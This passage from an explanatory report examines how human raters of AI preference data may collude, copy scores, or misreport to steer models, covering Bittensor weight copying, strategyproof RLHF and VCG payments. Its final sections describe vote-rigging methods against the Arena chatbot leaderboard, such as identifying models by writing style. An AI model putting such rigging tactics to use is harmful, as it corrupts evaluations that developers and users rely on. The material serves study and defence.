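Another way to make each expert check cover more raters is to arrange raters in layers, as de Alfaro and colleagues proposed for student grading in 2015. The teacher checks the top layer of students, and a peer prediction rule sets the rewards for each lower layer. If the students at the top have enough reason to be honest, those below them do too. But students have to know which layer they are in.

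On questions of taste, spot checks have the same drawback as gold questions, since raters may imitate the expert.

### Random pairing and identity checks

Most forms of deliberate collusion work only when a rater is paired with an accomplice. If one person controls five accounts out of 1,000 and the buyer pairs accounts at random, each of the five has a 0.4% chance of being paired with another of them. In a pool of ten accounts, the chance is 44%. Random pairing therefore limits collusion much less in projects that need a rare language or a medical specialty, because few raters qualify.

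Even in a large pool, a rule can spread until raters gain more by using it than by judging honestly. If a share x of the raters use the alphabet rule and the rest judge honestly, the rule's users score 0.5x on average and honest raters score 0.18(1 − x). The next table accounts for the time honest raters spend judging carefully.

| Value of a point | Honest rater's gain per pair if nobody colludes | Share of colluders at which the alphabet rule pays as well as honesty |
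|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 cent | 2% |
| $2 | 19 cents | 14% |
| $5 | 73 cents | 22% |

A buyer who pays just enough to make care worthwhile is therefore easy for colluding raters to exploit. Raising the value of a point helps, but the share in the last column never rises above 26%. Random pairing doesn't stop raters from copying a model, because copying is profitable without accomplices.

The buyer can also look for raters who agree suspiciously often. In the example, two honest raters who share 20 pairs would agree on all of them only about once in 2,200 times. But on easy pairs, where honest raters agree 95% of the time, they would agree on all 20 36% of the time. Colluders can avoid attention by disagreeing on purpose. If they disagree on one pair in ten, their score falls only from 0.50 to 0.40.

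Identity checks make it harder for one person to run several accounts, though the trade in rater accounts shows that people get around them. The checks also cost money, intrude on raters' privacy and may exclude honest people who lack the right documents. They can't stop verified raters from sharing a rule for choosing answers or using the same chatbot.

### Copied scores on Bittensor

Paying people to agree has led to copying on Bittensor, a network that rewards participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. In each of Bittensor's many separate markets, called subnets, "miners" supply a service, such as answers from an AI model, and "validators" score the miners' work. A validator earns more when its scores are close to the consensus, which gives more weight to validators who hold or attract more TAO.

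The scores were public, so validators could copy them instead of evaluating anything. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the foundation behind the network, reports that some validators did this and earned at least as much as honest ones. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers submitted the weighted median of everyone's scores. Since an honest validator sometimes disagrees with the others, the median was closer to the consensus and earned more for each unit of TAO held. Neither source gives the number of copiers.

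Bittensor's main remedy is to encrypt new scores and reveal them later, so that copiers see only old ones. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates one version of the system to December 2024. Before that, Opentensor simulated the idea using historical data from 30 subnets. On 20 of them, a long enough delay made a copier earn less per TAO held than the median validator. The delay needed ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. On the other 10, no delay Opentensor tried was enough.

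On all 30 subnets, including the 20 successful ones, copying still earned at least 82% of what an honest validator earned. Copiers therefore had no reason to stop, because their alternative was to lend their TAO to an honest validator, which typically charged an 18% fee. Longer delays also slow the discovery of good new miners, who may lose their places before validators recognize their work.

In a second working paper, *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), the Opentensor Foundation tried changing how quickly a validator's earnings respond to new scores. In a small simulation, this method cut a copier's earnings by about a quarter after a large change in a miner's performance, but by only 6% after a small one. In the second case, the method helped the copier in later rounds. On some real subnets, neither this method nor the delay was enough to deter copying.

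Hiding current scores doesn't stop raters from copying when the right scores rarely change, because they can copy old scores that are still accurate. This is less of a problem for preference data. A rater who sees a new pair has no old votes on it to copy, so the buyer only has to hide other raters' choices until everyone has voted. But hiding votes doesn't stop raters from independently choosing the longer answer or asking the same chatbot.

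Opentensor also suggests occasional tests with known answers, with larger penalties when the tests are rarer. If one item in 50 is a test, the penalty for failing has to be about 50 times what a cheat gains on each item. A buyer of preference data can rarely fine a rater and can usually withhold only the pay it still owes. If a cheat gains 17 cents a pair and one pair in 50 is a test, the buyer would need to hold back at least $8.50 in pay until it had checked the work.

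## When do raters misreport in order to steer the model?

A strategic rater misreports to change how the model behaves. They may read both answers closely and then vote for the one they like less, because they expect that vote to move the model in a direction they want. Other raters who misreport don't care how the model turns out. Those who collude or copy a chatbot want the pay, and careless raters want to save effort.

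Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model raters who misreport to pull the result towards their own views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that some raters may have ideological motives.

Checks designed for careless raters do little against strategic ones. A rater who wants a chatbot to favor one political party can pass every gold question about arithmetic, answer repeated pairs consistently, and misreport only on politics.

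### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three raters say how formal a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their ideal points are 4, 5 and 9, so honest reports give an average of 6. The first rater can pull the average down to 4.67, closer to their ideal of 4, by reporting 0. The third rater can respond by reporting 10, which raises the average to 5 and leaves two of the three reports false.

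If the developer uses the median instead, honest reports give a result of 5, and nobody gains by lying. The first rater can report anything below 5 without changing the result, and a report above 5 could only move it further from the 4 they want. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the third rater. This works when each rater has one ideal point and likes results less the further they are from it.

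The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far the other raters' ideal points are from it. The third rater's ideal point could be 6 or 10 and the result would still be 5.

Other rules can give a single rater even more power. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, examine one in which each rater divides 100% between two answers. The developer takes the lowest share that anyone gave each answer and rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. If one rater favors the first answer 60–40 and all the others favor the second 80–20, the lowest shares are 20% and 40%, so the first answer gets a third of the total. The dissenter can raise its share to about 60%, the figure they wanted, by claiming to favor it 87–13, no matter how many other raters there are.

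### Lying about a third answer

When raters choose between two answers and the majority wins, strategic voting is pointless, because voting for the answer they like less can only help it win. With three or more answers, a false vote on one pair can change the result for another pair.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to A and A to C. The developer collects equally many judgments on each pair and fits Bradley-Terry scores without knowing which group each judgment came from. The scores then rank the answers by average win rate.

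| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Average win rate: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| The smaller group claims to prefer C to A | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The smaller group gets its favorite to the top without lying about A and B. Ranking candidates by their wins in this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting system long known to invite such tactics. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how this gives raters a reason to misreport when a reward model pools people with different tastes.

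The tactic requires some knowledge of what others think, and it can backfire. If the larger group retaliates by claiming to prefer C to B, A wins again with 60%, but C, which everyone likes least, comes second with 50%.

### The price of removing the incentive

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from raters with different tastes are not strategyproof.

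One of their examples has two raters and two features of an answer, say brevity and warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on each feature, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on warmth. The developer picks the style with the higher total satisfaction, which is A, with 1 compared with 0.75 for B. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, this cancels out the second rater's preference for warmth, and the developer picks B. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

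In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the model almost useless to the group by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

Making a method fully strategyproof can reduce raters' total satisfaction just as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total, or 10% for ten raters. The proof relies on a theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one person or only ever choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater and the other nine want something very different, most of the possible satisfaction is lost. This is the worst case, and raters who broadly agree would lose much less.

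Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model independently. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, takes the median for every feature, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the model with the best worst-case result. Raters can still gain a little by lying because the estimates contain errors, but the most they can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of judgments per rater, so collecting four times as many judgments halves it.

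The limit on lost quality has two parts, one proportional to 1/√k and the other to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of judgments from each. Doubling the number of raters cuts the first part by 29%, but each rater must supply four times as many judgments to keep the second from growing, so the total number of judgments rises eightfold. The judgments also have to cover everything the model might do, since a rater who lies could push the model in any direction.

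The assumption that features are independent is demanding. A chatbot can't give a thorough explanation in ten words, so a developer can't always adjust detail without affecting brevity. The results are also purely theoretical.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study two other strategyproof methods. One holds a separate vote on each decision the model will face and counts only which option people prefer, not how strongly, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. The other follows one person chosen at random. In the formality example, the first rater would have a one-in-three chance of setting the level, and if chosen, would get a worse result by reporting 0 instead of 4. But random choice can produce extreme results. The three raters' combined distance from their ideal levels would average 6.7 points,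 compared with 5 under the median.

### Learning which raters to trust

Hao and Duan try to discourage exaggeration by reducing the influence of raters who turn out to be wrong. In each round, raters report how likely it is that the first of two answers is better. The developer combines their reports in a weighted average, trains the model, and later learns from customers which answer they preferred. It then multiplies each rater's weight by:

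1 − α × (the rater's average squared error)

Here α controls how quickly weights fall. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, α is about 0.2 under Hao and Duan's formula, so an honest rater loses 4.2% of their weight in a typical round and one who reports 100% loses 6%. After 100 rounds, the honest rater would have between six and seven times as much weight as the other.

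Hao and Duan prove that, over time, the weighted average becomes almost as accurate as the best single rater. The average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, but with equal weights it may not shrink.

The median also fails to prevent misreporting in their model. These raters want the developer to use their own report, unlike the raters in the formality example, who cared about the final result. Under the median rule, they all report the same figure, whatever they think.

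A more basic problem is that the method needs customers' verdicts on the same kinds of pairs, and a developer with plenty of those may not need the raters. Raters with unusual tastes would also lose influence by reporting honestly. The proof assumes that raters want as much weight as possible for its own sake, but a rater could gain weight through honest reports on routine questions, then use it to influence the model on the one subject they care about. Hao and Duan tested the method only with randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

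### Charging raters for their influence

Another way to discourage strategic voting is to charge people for the harm their reports do to everyone else. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves developed this idea between 1961 and 1973, and economists call the charge a VCG payment. Each person pays the difference between how satisfied the others would have been without them and how satisfied the others are with the actual result.

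In the example of brevity and warmth, the second rater alone would choose style A and get 0.5. The table shows what the first rater would pay.

| First rater's report | Style chosen | First rater's satisfaction | Second rater's satisfaction | Charge to first rater | First rater's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pretends to dislike warmth | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

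The lie no longer benefits the rater who tells it, but honest raters may also have to pay. The second rater owes 0.25 for an honest report because the first rater alone would have chosen B and preferred it.

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to organizations that share a model, such as hospitals with different specialties. They prove that, without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much it likes its least favorite answer. They then tested the payments using Llama 2, a small language model from Meta. In one test, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Each could get a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group. With the payments, honest reporting was most profitable in every case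 they tried.

To calculate the exact charges, the developer has to train an extra model for each group, without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation, such as reusing versions of the model saved during the main training run, but these weaken the guarantee of honesty.

Such charges could suit a few hospitals that already share a bill, but they make little sense for a crowd worker who expects to earn ten cents per comparison and would instead owe money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or that an AI company could build them into raters' pay. To deduct them from a fee, the developer would need to know how many dollars a change in the model is worth to each rater.

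Comparisons alone may be enough to estimate those values in some markets. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, calculate VCG payments from people's choices between pairs of options. They prove that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per person. But they apply this to paying households to change when they use electricity, where each household bears its own costs, whereas a rater's vote affects a model that millions of strangers may use.

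A developer could instead pay raters according to how much their judgments improve the model. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019) proposes estimating how much the model's error would change without each piece of data, and paying contributors in proportion to the improvement their data brings. With preference data, the developer would need a set of trusted judgments to measure that error. Raters could then earn more by matching the taste of whoever made those judgments, as they can with gold questions.

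### What pay changes

If a rater earns a flat fee of ten cents whichever answer they choose, the money gives them no reason to favor either answer or to be honest. Any outside motive can therefore change which one they choose.

For most raters, the motive to steer a model should be weak because one person has little effect. With 1,000 raters on the formality scale, someone who reports 0 instead of 4 moves the average by 0.004 points. Even if they would pay $100 to move it by a full point, the lie is worth 40 cents to them. Someone who controls 50 of the 1,000 accounts can move the average by 0.2 points, which is worth $20.

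Open paid voting makes this kind of influence cheaper. Paying users for votes, as Yupp did, gives people a reason to open several accounts even if they have no views about the model. Someone who wants to steer the result can hire people who already have accounts, or cast false votes themselves and earn money from each one, which helps cover the cost of manipulation.

A rater with a stake in a company gains when the ratings favor that company. Suppose a higher place in a public ranking is worth $50,000 to an AI developer and takes 2,500 votes to secure. Each vote is then worth $20, so a ten-cent bonus for honest voting would make no difference. A buyer can do more by asking raters about conflicts of interest and limiting how many judgments each person supplies.

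### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Studies of Arena, a public site where unpaid visitors compare chatbots, provide the most detailed evidence on how many false votes it takes to change a result. A high ranking on the site is valuable publicity. The site hides the models' names until visitors have voted.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. They found that simple software could recognize most models from their writing with about 95% accuracy, so an attacker could usually tell when to vote for the model they wanted to promote. Moving a model a few places on the leaderboard took between a few hundred and a few thousand votes. The attacker also had to go through many more comparisons, often tens of thousands, that did not include that model.

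Attackers can also save time by voting in comparisons that don't include the model they want to promote. The Bradley-Terry formula links all the scores, so a vote between two models can change the position of a third. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this to raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes in simulation (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*). *InterPol* (2026) found that voting against higher-ranked rivals, as well as for the favorite, cut the number of comparisons an attacker needed by at least half.

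*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) connects these attacks to the known weaknesses of the Borda count. Using data from Arena, it found that strategic voting could substantially change models' rankings and was cheap and simple. Two related tactics, manipulating which models were entered and which prompts were chosen, were also cheap and simple. The dataset was smaller than Arena's full record, so an attack on the main ranking would probably take more votes.

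Defenses mostly work by making each false vote more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on a site with no defenses would cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognize the model the attacker favors. Requiring people to log in with an email address or phone number makes extra accounts costly, and limiting votes per account forces attackers to buy more accounts. If an attack takes 50,000 comparisons and accounts cost $2 each, cutting the limit from 500 comparisons per account to 50 raises the cost of accounts from $200 to $2,000. Logging in is little trouble for most honest users, who already have an email address, but some may vote differently once they are no longer anonymous.

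A site can also look for unusual voting patterns. In the simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favorite was absent, but not those who hid by following the public ranking. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores helped expose the second kind, because their votes followed the errors. Larger errors made this method work better but made the ranking less useful to everyone else. Huang and colleagues accept that no defense would stop a rich attacker who hired enough real people.

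A private rating project is harder to attack in this way. The developer chooses the raters, raters don't see a public score they can try to change, and the developer can compare each person's votes with everyone else's. But a rater who wants to promote an opinion, rather than a company, doesn't need to know which model wrote an answer, because the opinion is in the text.

### What researchers have observed

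No published study appears to document raters misreporting their preferences to steer a model's training. Research on strategyproof methods has used proofs and simulations, and the leaderboard studies added simulated votes to past records. When Huang and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. That is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful attacker would have been hard to spot.

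Strategic voting would also be hard to recognize in training data, because honest confusion can produce similar patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings in two real datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent raters shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their explanation is that raters had weak opinions and read the questions differently, neither of which involves trying to steer the model.

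A developer could look for strategic voting by randomly assigning raters to one of two real projects that use the same pairs. One project would use the judgments to train a model, and the other would only publish them in a survey. Raters would know how their votes would be used. Careless raters should behave the same way in both projects, while strategic raters should give more one-sided answers when their votes affect the model. A difference between the two sets of results wouldn't be enough to show strategic voting, because honest raters might also take more care when their votes train a model. The developer would also need to check whether individual raters' votes became more extreme on subjects they cared about.
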